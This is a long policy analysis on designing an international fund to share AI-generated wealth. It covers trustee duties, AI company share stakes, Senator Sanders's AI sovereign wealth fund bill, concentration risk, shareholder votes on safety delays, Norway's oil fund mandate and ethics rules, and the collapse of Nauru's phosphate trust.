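The managers of an AI fund would fit the first step well if millions of people relied on its payments. The last step is easier to dispute, because governments and voters commonly assume that a state may put its own citizens first. Criddle and Fox-Decent can answer that a fiduciary may serve several groups at once if it treats them fairly. Tamrat (2017), reviewing the book, points out the practical difficulty that states pursue their own interests and international decision-making is increasingly fragmented.

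Charity law and international law partly answer a more basic objection, which is that nobody can enforce a duty owed to everyone because each person's loss is tiny and there is no attorney general for the world. An English charity can serve an enormous public and still answer to the Attorney General, so the number of people is not the real obstacle. States can also enforce some shared duties. In 2022 the International Court of Justice allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, although The Gambia had suffered no special injury, because all parties to the Genocide Convention have an interest in compliance with it.

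In both examples, the law specifies who can enforce the duty. Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory gives the founders of an AI fund a reason to include a duty to humanity in its rules, but it does not specify who could enforce that duty, so the founders would still have to decide who could bring a case.

### A trustee whose government wants the money

Suppose Indonesia nominates one of the trustees, and its finance minister asks her to support a $2 billion port near Surabaya. Under English law, the minister has no right to direct her, just as the miners' union had no right to direct the trustees it nominated. She may vote for the port if she honestly thinks it is the best use of the money, but not to please the minister. A board member of a Swiss foundation would have to apply much the same test, judging the port against the foundation's purpose.

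If the fund were a treaty organisation with a board of government delegates, a delegate's job might be to argue for her minister's project. The UN Pension Board tries to combine representation with a duty to everyone the fund serves. Its 33 members are drawn equally from the member organisations' governing bodies, executive heads and staff, but all must act in the best interest of participants and beneficiaries "as a whole".

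A clause that requires trustees to act independently settles their legal duty, but it doesn't remove pressure from a minister who may control a trustee's reappointment or next job. The founders should also give trustees a single fixed term that no government can cut short, and bar them from voting on projects in their own countries. Governments could still argue for their projects in a separate assembly that does not control the money.

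### People poor today and people born in 2100

The fund might have to choose between spending $10 billion on malnourished children now and investing it for people born in 2100. English law requires trustees to be fair between groups, but this duty mainly concerns how they decide. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman*, pensioners complained that pension trustees had used a surplus mainly to help members who were still working, but the complaint failed. Anyone challenging such a choice has to show that the trustees reached it improperly, according to Maitland Chambers' *Thomas Edge & Ors v Pensions Ombudsman & Eric Christian George Nicholson*.

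An English court would therefore probably accept either use of the $10 billion if the deed included both groups and the trustees had properly considered both. Saving the money for 2100 would be a breach if the deed covered only people alive today, and spending the whole corpus now would probably be a breach if it also covered later generations.

Suppose an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income. Then saving does more good than spending now only if the fund's return is higher than the growth in beneficiaries' incomes. At 3.5% a year above inflation, $10 billion would grow to about $128 billion by 2100. If beneficiaries' incomes grew 2% a year, that money would do about three times as much good in 2100 as the $10 billion would today. If their incomes grew 5% a year, it would do about a third as much. AI could raise both the return and income growth, and nobody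 knows by how much, so this calculation helps but can't settle whether to spend or save.

The UN pension fund's rules protect benefits that staff have already earned better than they protect future staff. The General Assembly can change the rules, but it cannot take away those earned benefits. In December 2025 the General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* invited the Pension Board to study options that would lower contributions while respecting earned rights. Future staff would probably bear most of any resulting cut in benefits. People born in 2100 would be in an even weaker position, because they have earned no benefits and cannot object to decisions made now.

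Founders who want to protect future people should name them as beneficiaries, state that being born later does not by itself make someone's welfare count for less, and set a minimum inflation-adjusted value for the corpus. They could appoint someone to represent future people when the trustees want to take the corpus below that minimum. The spending rule would then determine how much the fund could pay out above the minimum.

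### An order from governments that would harm beneficiaries

Suppose the member states vote to make the fund buy $50 billion of their bonds at 1% interest, when similar bonds pay 4%. The beneficiaries would lose about $1.5 billion a year.

If member governments voted on how to invest the fund's money, an English trustee could ignore the vote unless the trust deed gave governments a power to direct investments. Such a power can be dangerous. Under a model law adopted by a number of American states, a trustee generally has to follow a valid direction unless doing so would be wilful misconduct. A Swiss foundation has no members who could vote on its investments. An official of an international organisation would have the most trouble refusing, because the rule against taking instructions from a government doesn't cover a formal decision by the organisation's own assembly.

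UN staff have lost money through an arrangement between governments. Under agreements that the General Assembly approved around 1980, the pension fund transferred many Soviet employees' entitlements to the Soviet social security system. After the Soviet Union broke up, many of those people received very small pensions.

More recently, the Assembly has left the Secretary-General room to refuse. Its 2025 resolution asks him to invest in developing countries "wherever this serves the interests of the participants and the beneficiaries". Since 2021 it has also asked him to explore impact investing, which seeks social or environmental benefits alongside a return. *Management of Investments* (Bishopric, 2025), a note for a federation of UN retirees, reports about $280 million of such investments in 2024, or about 0.3% of the fund. The Assembly's requests have therefore not yet redirected much money.

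People who resist may still put their careers at risk. Staff representatives urged governments to refuse Secretary-General António Guterres the authority to borrow money for the UN pension fund to invest in derivatives. InDepthNews' *Concern about the UN Pension Fund's Administration* reports that they were then accused of breaking a staff rule against lobbying governments to change his decisions. They were trying to protect pensioners, but as UN employees they also owed loyalty to the organisation.

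An AI fund's treaty could let governments change the fund's general rules by a large majority, but not retroactively, while forbidding them to order a particular investment or payment. It should also place trustees' duty to beneficiaries above any resolution governments pass, and protect trustees from dismissal when they refuse an order because of that duty.

Trustees who are unsure whether to obey would need a body they can ask. English trustees can seek a court's approval before a momentous decision. In *KO UK Pension Trustees Ltd v Susan Margaret Barker*, the trustee sought approval to wind up a pension scheme and use the surplus to raise everyone's benefits, perhaps by about 27%. A treaty fund could give a tribunal the same power, with a short deadline for its ruling. Governments would have to accept the ruling, and there is a precedent for that. In 1954 the International Court of Justice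 advised that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay compensation awarded by the UN's staff tribunal.

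## Holding shares in AI companies

An AI company could pay the fund in shares instead of cash. If the fund kept them, its value would rise and fall with the company's, and its trustees would have to decide how to vote on company matters, perhaps including how quickly to release new systems.

### Four ways for wealth to enter the fund

| Form | When the fund gets value | Who bears the cost | How a company could avoid it |
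|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from profits | Once profits are high enough | Shareholders at that time | Refusing to sign, or shifting and reinvesting profits |
| Newly issued shares | At once, though only on paper | Existing shareholders, who end up with a smaller fraction | Moving the valuable business elsewhere, or issuing many more shares later |
| Warrants or convertible bonds | When the company's value passes a threshold | Shareholders at that time | Splitting up the company so that no part passes the threshold |
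| Tax revenue | After a law takes effect | Shareholders, and probably some customers and staff | Moving abroad, or lobbying for repeal |

A company can give the fund a stake without spending cash by issuing new shares. If a company with 100 shares issues 100 more to the fund, the fund owns half of it, and someone who had 10% now has 5%. For a 5% stake, the company would need to issue only about 5.3 new shares. But the shares give the fund no money to spend until the company pays a dividend or the fund sells them. Unless the contract protects the fund's stake, the company can reduce that stake by issuing large numbers of new shares to staff.

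A warrant, such as the one the OpenAI Foundation holds, fixes the terms for obtaining shares later. Suppose a warrant lets the fund buy 1% of a company for $20 billion, which values the company at $2 trillion. If the company reaches $10 trillion, the fund gains $80 billion. If it never passes $2 trillion, the warrant expires worthless. A convertible bond is a loan that can turn into shares. It protects the fund better because a solvent company has to repay the loan even if its value never reaches $2 trillion. However, someone must first give the fund money to lend.

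Tax can reach companies that would never sign a contract, but voters could stop the payments abroad at any election.

### Before the windfall or after it?

The Collective Intelligence Project argues for spreading ownership before a windfall arrives. A company that signs a Windfall Clause promises to share its profits, but it owes little until it is extraordinarily rich, and by then it might be powerful enough to overturn or ignore the promise. Governments might also break up the company before it gets that rich. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, was broken up after its revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world output. Even if all that revenue had been profit, the company would have owed less than 1% of it under the Clause.

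But the Project understates what the Clause would require from a company whose profits equal 10% of world output. It puts the payment at about 1.81% of those profits. Under the illustrative brackets, the payment would be 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of the profits.

Early ownership has support on the American right too. Vice-President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

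The main objection to early ownership is that it costs companies much more than signing the Clause. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion in March 2026, whereas the Oxford paper proposing the Clause put its expected cost to a firm in 2019 at $649 million. The two figures rest on different assumptions, but a company willing to sign the Clause might well refuse to hand over shares. The fund could also own the wrong companies. A fund that bought shares in every leading AI company in 2014 would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

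Stock market listings, which the Project suggests encouraging, do not by themselves spread ownership widely. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares, according to The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?* A small stake now plus a warrant seems a sensible compromise, because the fund would own something even if the company later broke its promises, and would get much more if the company became enormous.

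### Senator Sanders's bill for a 50% stake

The most detailed plan for public ownership is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax that AI companies pay in new shares, leaving the US Treasury with half of each company. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business and would owe shares only in that business.

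The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5% of that each year would give everyone in the United States a little over $1,000.

Much of the bill tries to stop companies from escaping:

- When a company issues more shares, including to its staff, it owes the fund a matching number.
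- Buying back shares does not reduce what a company owes.
- A company that underpays owes shares as if the rate were 60%.
- A company that moves its legal home abroad can still count as American, for example if its old shareholders keep more than half of it. There is an exception for companies that do substantial business in the new country.

An international fund could write the rules on new shares and buybacks into a contract, but it would need a government's help to pursue a company that moved abroad to escape a tax.

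#### Where would the yearly payment come from?

The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion. Because other investors would own the other half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive that much. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay dividends at only a small fraction of that 5% rate, and argues that the fund can't both keep its influence and spend its wealth.

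That conflict is real but would develop fairly slowly. If the law let the fund sell 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, and it would still be a very powerful shareholder.

Sanders's office also says that companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if their price halved, a $1,000 payment would eventually fall to about $500, and people who relied on it would bear that loss.

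#### Criticism and status

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let AI companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue them, but Congress could still use other money. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that a government that buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them can't be a neutral regulator if it also owns them (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Norway offers some support for this worry, since it still issues licences for oil and gas in the Arctic, as Prospect notes. An international fund would have less of this problem because it wouldn't regulate companies itself, although the governments on its board might regulate the ones it owned.

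The Center Square reports that other critics expect AI companies to move abroad. Cameron doubts that the shares would still be worth $7 trillion after the government took half of each company and said it wanted to be able to slow the company down.

BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

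### The 5% plan attributed to Sam Altman

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested that his company and other leading AI developers each give the US government 5% of their shares. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The Fulcrum estimates that the total would be around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta also took part. The government would sell the shares over ten years and then close the fund. Selling equal portions each year at steady prices would raise $80 billion a year, or about $235 for each American.

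The ten-year sale is the least certain part of the plan, because The Fulcrum's article is an opinion piece and is hard to reconcile with what a person familiar with the talks told Semafor. That person described a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which keeps its capital and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

Selling the shares within ten years would give the government less reason to protect AI companies as its stake shrank, and would make the public less dependent on a handful of share prices. But people who lost their jobs in the eleventh year would get nothing from the sales. Steven Hill, writing in The Fulcrum, calls the plan a temporary "Band-Aid" and thinks the government should insist on more than 5%. Prospect suggests that Altman may regard 5% as a cheap way to discourage regulation.

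No other developer appears to have agreed to take part. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that the White House and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. The Next Web (2026) notes that nobody has settled what voting rights the government's shares would carry, or how they would fit with the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, according to Fortune (2026).

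By October the plan looked even weaker. Cameron cites a report that Altman had privately rejected it, and quotes President Trump's answer when *TIME* asked about taking a national share: "I might. Maybe I could do that."

### Both plans serve one country

Neither plan would pay anyone outside the United States, although the Sanders bill describes AI as the product of "humanity's collective intelligence". If shared equally among everyone in the world, the bill's $350 billion a year would come to about $43 per person, and the $80 billion from the 5% plan would come to about $10.

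A national plan could also reduce an international fund's stake in AI companies. If the fund already held 5% of OpenAI, the Sanders bill would cut its stake to 2.5%, because the company would have to double its shares and give all the new ones to the Treasury. If the fund's founders accept shares, they should therefore ask the American government for an exemption, though they may not get one.

### Why a large stake in one company is risky

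A fund can lose money in the long run on a share whose average yearly return is high. If $100 rises by 50% one year and falls by 50% the next, $75 is left, even though the average return is zero. A useful approximation is:

long-run growth ≈ average return − ½ × variance

The variance is the square of the volatility, which measures how far yearly returns usually stray from their average. For a single stock with an average return of 10% and volatility of 50%, subtracting half the variance gives 10% − 12.5%, so the investment shrinks by about 2.5% a year. A broad portfolio with an average return of 7% and volatility of 15% grows by about 5.9% a year.

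Here is what would happen to $100 billion over 30 years under the standard model of share prices, in which each year's return is independent of the last:

| | One stock | Broad portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth per year | −2.5% | 5.9% |
| Middle outcome after 30 years | $47 billion | $583 billion |
| Average outcome after 30 years | $2.0 trillion | $817 billion |
| Chance of ending below $100 billion | 61% | 2% |

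The single stock has the higher average because it occasionally produces an enormous gain. An investor with many independent bets of this kind might accept those odds. The international fund would make the bet only once, and people who depended on its payments would have no other fund to fall back on.

Owning shares in several AI companies provides limited diversification because their prices tend to rise and fall together. If the fund split its money equally between five such stocks and the correlation between each pair were 0.6, it would grow by only about 1.5% a year. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what AI shares will return.

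A small holding is much less dangerous. Suppose the single stock has a correlation of 0.5 with the broad portfolio, and the fund regularly rebalances between them. Growth is highest with about 8% of the money in the stock, but barely above the 5.9% from the broad portfolio alone. With half the money in the stock, growth falls to about 4.2%. So a fund that received all its wealth as shares in one company would have good reason to sell most of them, although it might need years to do so without pushing the price down.

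### Could AI shares insure people against lower wages?

The fund might reasonably keep more AI shares than this calculation suggests, because they could act as insurance. If AI replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the companies that make the AI may become more valuable. A fund that owned them would then have more to pay out just when she lost her income. Insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money on average, so a poor growth rate alone isn't enough reason to hold fewer of these shares.

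The argument needs four things to be true:

1. AI companies become more valuable when AI lowers wages.
2. The fund owns the companies that gain.
3. Share prices do not already reflect most of the gain.
4. The payments reach people who lose wages, and are large enough to matter.

The first two are doubtful because AI could be very useful without making its developers rich. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) notes that companies with factories or distribution networks may take the profits instead. If a model helps discover a drug, for example, its developer might earn only a fee for access while the drug company keeps the rest. Competition between developers could also drive prices down, so that customers get most of the benefit. The worker in Manila could then lose her job while AI shares were falling.

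Peterson also calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify the prices investors paid in the spring of 2026. The two companies' combined revenue was then running at about $71 billion a year.

| Combined valuation | Revenue needed, demanding assumptions | Revenue needed, generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 trillion (spring 2026 funding rounds) | $2.79 trillion a year | $733 billion a year |
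| $3.4 trillion (later reported talks and expectations) | $5.37 trillion a year | $1.41 trillion a year |

The demanding case assumes that investors want a 15% annual return and that the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as free cash. The generous case assumes a 10% return and 40% of revenue. In the demanding case, about three-quarters of the companies' value at the spring valuations comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year.

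These numbers matter for the third premise because investors are already paying for great success. If AI succeeds about as much as they expect, the shares may earn only an ordinary return while wages fall. The shares would be good insurance against falling wages mainly if AI companies did even better than the market now predicts. A fund that received its shares free would still face this problem, since it could sell them and invest the money elsewhere.

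The size of the payments is another difficulty. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. If AI took away a tenth of that, replacing it would cost $1.2 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need $24 trillion to cover this, more than three times the value Sanders's office estimates for a 50% stake. Equal payments to everyone would also go mostly to people who had not lost their jobs.

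A broad portfolio already provides some of this insurance. Seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up roughly a third of the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies, and the rest of the market includes many businesses that could profit by replacing workers with AI. A fund under a Windfall Clause would also receive more cash when AI profits soared. The insurance argument therefore justifies a modest extra holding spread across AI developers, chipmakers and companies that use AI, but not keeping most of the money in two or three AI companies.

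### Who should vote the shares?

The fund could vote its shares, abstain, copy the way other shareholders vote, or hold shares without votes. Abstaining can decide the outcome. Delaware law generally requires a merger to be approved by a majority of all voting shares, not just those voted. If the fund held 20% of a company's voting shares and abstained, and the other shareholders favoured a merger by 60% to 40%, only 48% of all voting shares would support it and the merger would fail.

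| What the fund does | Shares in favour, as a portion of all voting shares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes yes | 68% | Merger passes |
| Votes no | 48% | Merger fails |
| Abstains | 48% | Merger fails |
| Mirrors the other shareholders | 60% | Merger passes |
| Holds non-voting shares | 60% | Merger passes |

Mirroring leaves the decision to the other shareholders, and the fund can still change its policy later. With non-voting shares, the fund would have no vote even if the company's managers tried to cheat it. But a company might be more willing to give non-voting shares, especially if it feared that governments would use the fund's votes for their own purposes.

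Under Sanders's bill, by contrast, seven commissioners would vote all the shares and put as many directors on each company's board as the shares allowed. The president would nominate the commissioners from congressional lists, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, they could block almost any shareholder resolution. To limit abuse, the bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter. It would also bar commissioners from owning shares in AI companies and from working for them within five years of leaving the commission.

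Special classes of shares, such as the one that gives Anthropic's founders their majority, can leave ordinary shareholders with little power. The bill addresses this by taking half of every class. If that rule is read literally, it covers the single share held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic would then have to issue a second such share to the commission, and the trust and the commission could deadlock over the choice of directors.

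An international fund would probably do best to start by mirroring other shareholders' votes on ordinary business and deciding its own vote only on a short, published list of subjects. The list could include safety and any change that would reduce the fund's stake. This approach would give governments fewer chances to use the fund against a company they disliked, while letting the trustees act on the matters most important to the beneficiaries.

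### When slower deployment is safer but less profitable

Suppose the fund has $488 billion, including $20 billion of shares in one AI company. Shareholders are voting on whether to delay a new model by six months for more safety tests. The delay would reduce the company's value by 5%, costing the fund $1 billion. It would also halve the chance of a disaster that destroys the company, from 2% to 1%.

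For someone who owns only this company's shares, the delay is a bad deal, because it costs 5% of their value to avoid a 1% chance of losing all of it. For the fund, it depends on how far the damage would spread:

- **The disaster hurts only the company.** The delay saves the fund an expected $0.2 billion, so it costs more than it saves.
- **The disaster also cuts the fund's other investments by a quarter.** The expected saving rises to about $1.4 billion, so the delay is worth its cost.
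- **The disaster also costs each of eight billion people $200.** The delay prevents another $16 billion of expected harm, far more than it costs the fund.

A diversified fund can therefore have stronger financial reasons than the company's other shareholders to favour safety. It may also recover part of the $1 billion if it owns the rivals that gain customers during the delay. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay may do little to improve safety.

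Under *Cowan v Scargill*, trustees of a dividend-paying trust might have to ignore harm that does not reduce the fund's value. The Sanders bill avoids this by letting directors appointed under it put public safety ahead of profit and protecting them from lawsuits for doing so. But it lists safety alongside financial solvency, workers' welfare, competition and the environment without ranking them, so a commission could approve a risky release on the grounds that it kept the company solvent.

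The bill also forbids the commission from voting in a way that coordinates competing companies. This sensibly guards against price-fixing, but it might also stop the commission from asking OpenAI and Anthropic to delay together. A joint delay would often be safer than one company stopping alone, so an international fund should ask competition authorities in advance which safety agreements it may support.

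Altman has said that OpenAI will put its mission first, and that if the share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). A fund that millions of people depend on could make that promise harder to keep. If a safety delay cut AI shares by 5%, a $1,000 yearly payment would eventually shrink by $50, and recipients would see that loss more clearly than a disaster the delay had prevented. The founders could reduce this pressure by giving the fund's votes on safety to a separate panel with no responsibility for returns, and by selling enough AI shares that no single company's delay would noticeably change payments.

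## The investment mandate

The fund's managers would need a written investment mandate that sets their goals, what they may hold and how much risk to take, including how many AI shares to keep and what else to buy. The trustees' duties of loyalty and care apply to whatever the mandate leaves open.

The fullest public example is the mandate of Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. Norway's finance ministry (Finansdepartementet) sets most of the terms in *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), which it amended in November 2025. Norges Bank, the central bank, runs the fund through Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), and the bank's board adds further limits in NBIM's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*.

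### What each part controls

| Part | What it controls | Norway's version | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What managers aim for | The highest return after costs, within the limits below | Ministry |
| Reference portfolio | The mix against which the owner judges managers | 70% shares, 30% bonds | Ministry, with parliament's endorsement |
| Permitted assets | What managers may buy | Mainly listed shares and tradable bonds, plus up to 7% unlisted property and 2% unlisted renewable energy | Ministry |
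| Limit on deviation | How far managers may stray from the reference portfolio | An expected 1.25 percentage points a year, and at least 60% overlap | Ministry, then the bank's board |
| Cap on stakes | How much of one company the fund may own | 10% of voting shares, except in property and renewable energy companies | Ministry |
| Liquidity | How easily the fund can raise cash | At least 7.5% in bonds of five large governments and the EU | Bank's board |
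| Currency | The money in which the fund measures returns | A basket that matches the reference portfolio | Ministry |
| Exclusions | What managers may not own | Norwegian assets, Russian assets, oil producers and companies on an ethical blacklist | Ministry, with parliament's endorsement of the ethical framework |
| Costs | What managers may spend | A yearly ceiling | Ministry, after a proposal from the bank |

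The reference portfolio, or benchmark, is a list of investments that managers could copy. In Norway's fund, it matters far more than the managers' skill. *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (Ministry of Finance, 2026) attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money Norway paid in and the return on the benchmark. Over the past 20 years, the managers have beaten the benchmark by an average of 0.12 percentage points a year. The founders of an AI fund should therefore probably focus more on the split between shares and bonds than on hiring highly skilled investors.

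The deviation limit means, roughly, that the fund's return should be within 1.25 percentage points of the benchmark's in two years out of three. In 2025 the return fell short of the benchmark by 0.28 percentage points, or 50 billion kroner, according to NBIM's *Annual report 2025*. It was the third shortfall in a row, and NBIM's chief executive blamed it mainly on property.

Management costs are easy to overlook at this scale. Norway's fund spent 0.038% of its assets on management in 2025. At that rate, managing the $488 billion in the Windfall Clause's worked case would cost about $185 million a year, compared with $4.9 billion at a 1% fee.

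Norway's fund is barred from investing in Norwegian assets, which makes it harder for politicians to use the fund for projects at home. An AI fund could not copy this ban because it would have beneficiaries in every country. Forbidding governments to order particular investments would provide some of the same protection.

#### Who decides in Norway

Norway's parliament endorses the most important choices about risk and ethics, and the ministry writes them into the mandate. Norges Bank picks investments and votes the shares independently of the ministry. The bank has a right to comment before the ministry makes significant changes to the mandate.

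This process makes losses easier to accept. The fund lost about 23% in 2008, but it kept buying shares and gained from the recovery. An international fund would have no parliament to accept the risk of such a loss in advance, so its governing body should formally approve the proportion to be held in shares, along with an estimate of how much the fund could lose in a bad year, before any money arrives.

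### Norway's exposure to large technology companies

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, well over $2 trillion, at the end of September 2026 (NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026)). According to NBIM's *The investments*, it held 72.1% in shares, 25.8% in bonds, 1.6% in unlisted property and 0.5% in unlisted renewable energy at the end of June.

The fund's ten largest shareholdings, seven of them in American technology firms, made up 21.3% of its equity portfolio at the end of 2025, or about 15% of the whole fund. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, NBIM's chief executive, Tangen (2026), told parliament that the fund had never been so concentrated. If all ten holdings lost half their value, the fund would lose about 1,600 billion kroner, roughly what Tangen said it had earned from the seven largest American technology companies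 in five years.

Norway's benchmark already gives American companies less weight than their share of the market. It counts developed European companies at 2.5 times their market size and most others at 1.5 times, but American and Canadian companies at just their market size. Even so, the United States makes up slightly more than half of the benchmark, and the ministry has asked Norges Bank to analyse the concentration risk.

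The 10% cap does not limit this risk, because it restricts how much of a company the fund owns, not how much of the fund is in that company. An AI fund that held 5% of OpenAI and nothing else would comply with Norway's cap. It would need a second cap, perhaps limiting each company to 5% of the fund. Managers would then have to sell shares in the most successful companies, and would fall behind the benchmark if those shares kept rising. For a fund that starts with a large gift of AI shares, the reduced risk seems worth that drawback.

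The mandate would also need a clause on gifts. Norway's managers may buy shares in an unlisted company only if its board has expressed an intention to list. An AI fund might receive shares in a company with no such plans, so its managers would need permission to keep them and a deadline, say five years, for bringing the holding within the ordinary limits.

### Norway's dispute over ethical exclusions

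Norway's ethical rules covered products, such as nuclear weapons and tobacco, and conduct, such as serious human rights abuses. A Council on Ethics recommended companies for exclusion, and Norges Bank decided whether to exclude them. The blacklist had 104 companies at the end of 2024, according to ai-CIO's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*.

The war in Gaza strained the rules. In August 2025 Norges Bank excluded Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel had used to destroy Palestinian property, and the US State Department objected. The same reasoning might have applied to technology companies that sold services to the Israeli government. IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, reports that the fund might have had to sell some of its large technology holdings.

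On 4 November 2025 parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the guidelines (European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*). Under temporary rules, the Council still tells Norges Bank which companies it is concerned about, but no longer recommends excluding them. The bank can talk to those companies, vote against their boards or sell its shares because of financial risk. Companies already excluded stay excluded unless the bank readmits them.

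A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former head of the central bank, reviewed the fund's rules and reported on 15 October 2026. Its proposals would let the fund own companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, and would allow economic considerations to outweigh ethical ones (Tveitdal, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026). They would also give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up on companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026).

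*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the proposal on nuclear weapons immediately angered critics. A Nordic centre for sustainable finance told Tveitdal that the committee's approach would in practice weaken the fund's climate requirements. The ministry planned a public consultation before taking the matter to parliament, and the temporary rules apply until a new framework replaces them.

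#### When the excluded company is enormous

Excluding Caterpillar hardly affected the fund's return, but excluding several of the largest technology companies could. Suppose three excluded companies would have made up 9% of the value of the fund's shares. Excluding them would be one of the largest bets in the portfolio. If they beat the rest by 10 percentage points in one year, the whole fund's return would be about 0.6 points lower, five times the managers' average yearly gain over the benchmark. If they trailed the rest by as much, the return would be higher by a similar amount.

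Norway also removes excluded companies from the benchmark. This is fair to the managers, who did not choose the exclusions, but it means the usual comparison of the fund's return with the benchmark does not show the cost of the exclusions. An AI fund should publish its return both with and without the excluded companies.

Norwegian academics cited by IPE welcomed the pause because they thought large, "arbitrary" exclusions threatened the fund's close tracking of the index. That is a reasonable concern for a pension fund. But if economic considerations can override ethical ones, a company becomes harder to exclude as it grows, even if it behaves no better than a smaller company on the blacklist.

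This problem would be worse for an AI fund, because the largest companies might also be its donors. The founders should settle the rules before anyone knows which company will break them. They could exclude the makers of a few products outright and send complaints about conduct to a panel that has no role in raising money. Before considering a sale of shares in one of the largest companies, the panel could order the fund's managers to vote against the company's board. Voting against the board is a weaker sanction than exclusion, but the fund is more likely to use it.

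### Protecting capital or seeking growth

The World Bank keeps the money it holds for trust funds mainly in highly rated bonds and bank deposits, while Norway accepts large swings in value in return for growth.

Suppose a cautious fund and a growth fund each start with $100 billion and pay nothing out. The cautious fund earns an assumed steady return of 0.5% a year above inflation. The growth fund earns 3% a year above inflation, Norway's official estimate for its own fund, with yearly swings of about 11% around that rate. All amounts are in today's money.

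| | Cautious mandate | Growth mandate |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 years, middle outcome | $101 billion | $106 billion |
| After 2 years, if returns are worse than in nine cases out of ten | About $101 billion | $87 billion |
| After 30 years, middle outcome | $116 billion | $243 billion |
| After 30 years, if returns are worse than in nine cases out of ten | About $116 billion | $112 billion |

Over two years, the growth mandate risks a serious loss for a small likely gain. Over 30 years, its middle outcome is more than twice that of the cautious mandate, and even its bad outcome is close to the cautious result. The model probably underestimates the danger of a decades-long crisis, but the difference is large enough that a permanent fund should accept considerable risk.

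A cautious mandate also protects the fund's nominal value better than its purchasing power. If returns fell half a percentage point short of inflation every year, after 30 years the $100 billion would buy only what $86 billion buys today.

An AI fund could use both mandates by keeping two or three years of planned payments in safe bonds and investing the rest for growth. It would then not have to sell shares at low prices during a crash to pay people. The size of the safe part would depend on the spending rule.

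### How Nauru lost its phosphate money

Phosphate once made Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, one of the richest countries in the world per person. The Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust was meant to support the islanders after the mines ran out. By one common estimate, the trust's value fell from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to about A$138 million in 2002.

Nauru used its phosphate money to build a 52-storey office tower in Melbourne, which opened in 1977, and to invest in hotels and other property around the Pacific. The trust put tens of millions of dollars into fake bank notes sold by fraudsters. Nauru also financed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks in 1993. Meanwhile, the government spent more than it earned, and Nauru borrowed against the property. In 2004 a lender owed more than A$200 million appointed receivers, who took over the tower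 and other Australian buildings and then sold them.

Four clauses in Norway's mandate address these mistakes:

| What happened in Nauru | Missing clause | Norway's version |
|---|---|---|
| The trust relied heavily on a few properties | A limit on property | Unlisted property may not exceed 7% of the fund |
| It bought fraudulent securities | Approval of each type of investment | The bank's board must approve every instrument and market in advance |
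| Nauru borrowed against the assets | A limit on debt | Managers may not borrow to take more risk in shares and bonds |
| The public could not easily see the losses | Independent valuation and public reports | An outsider values unlisted property every year, and the bank reports publicly |

A limit on property would have spread the risk most, although not all the buildings were bad investments. The limit on debt might have saved the tower.

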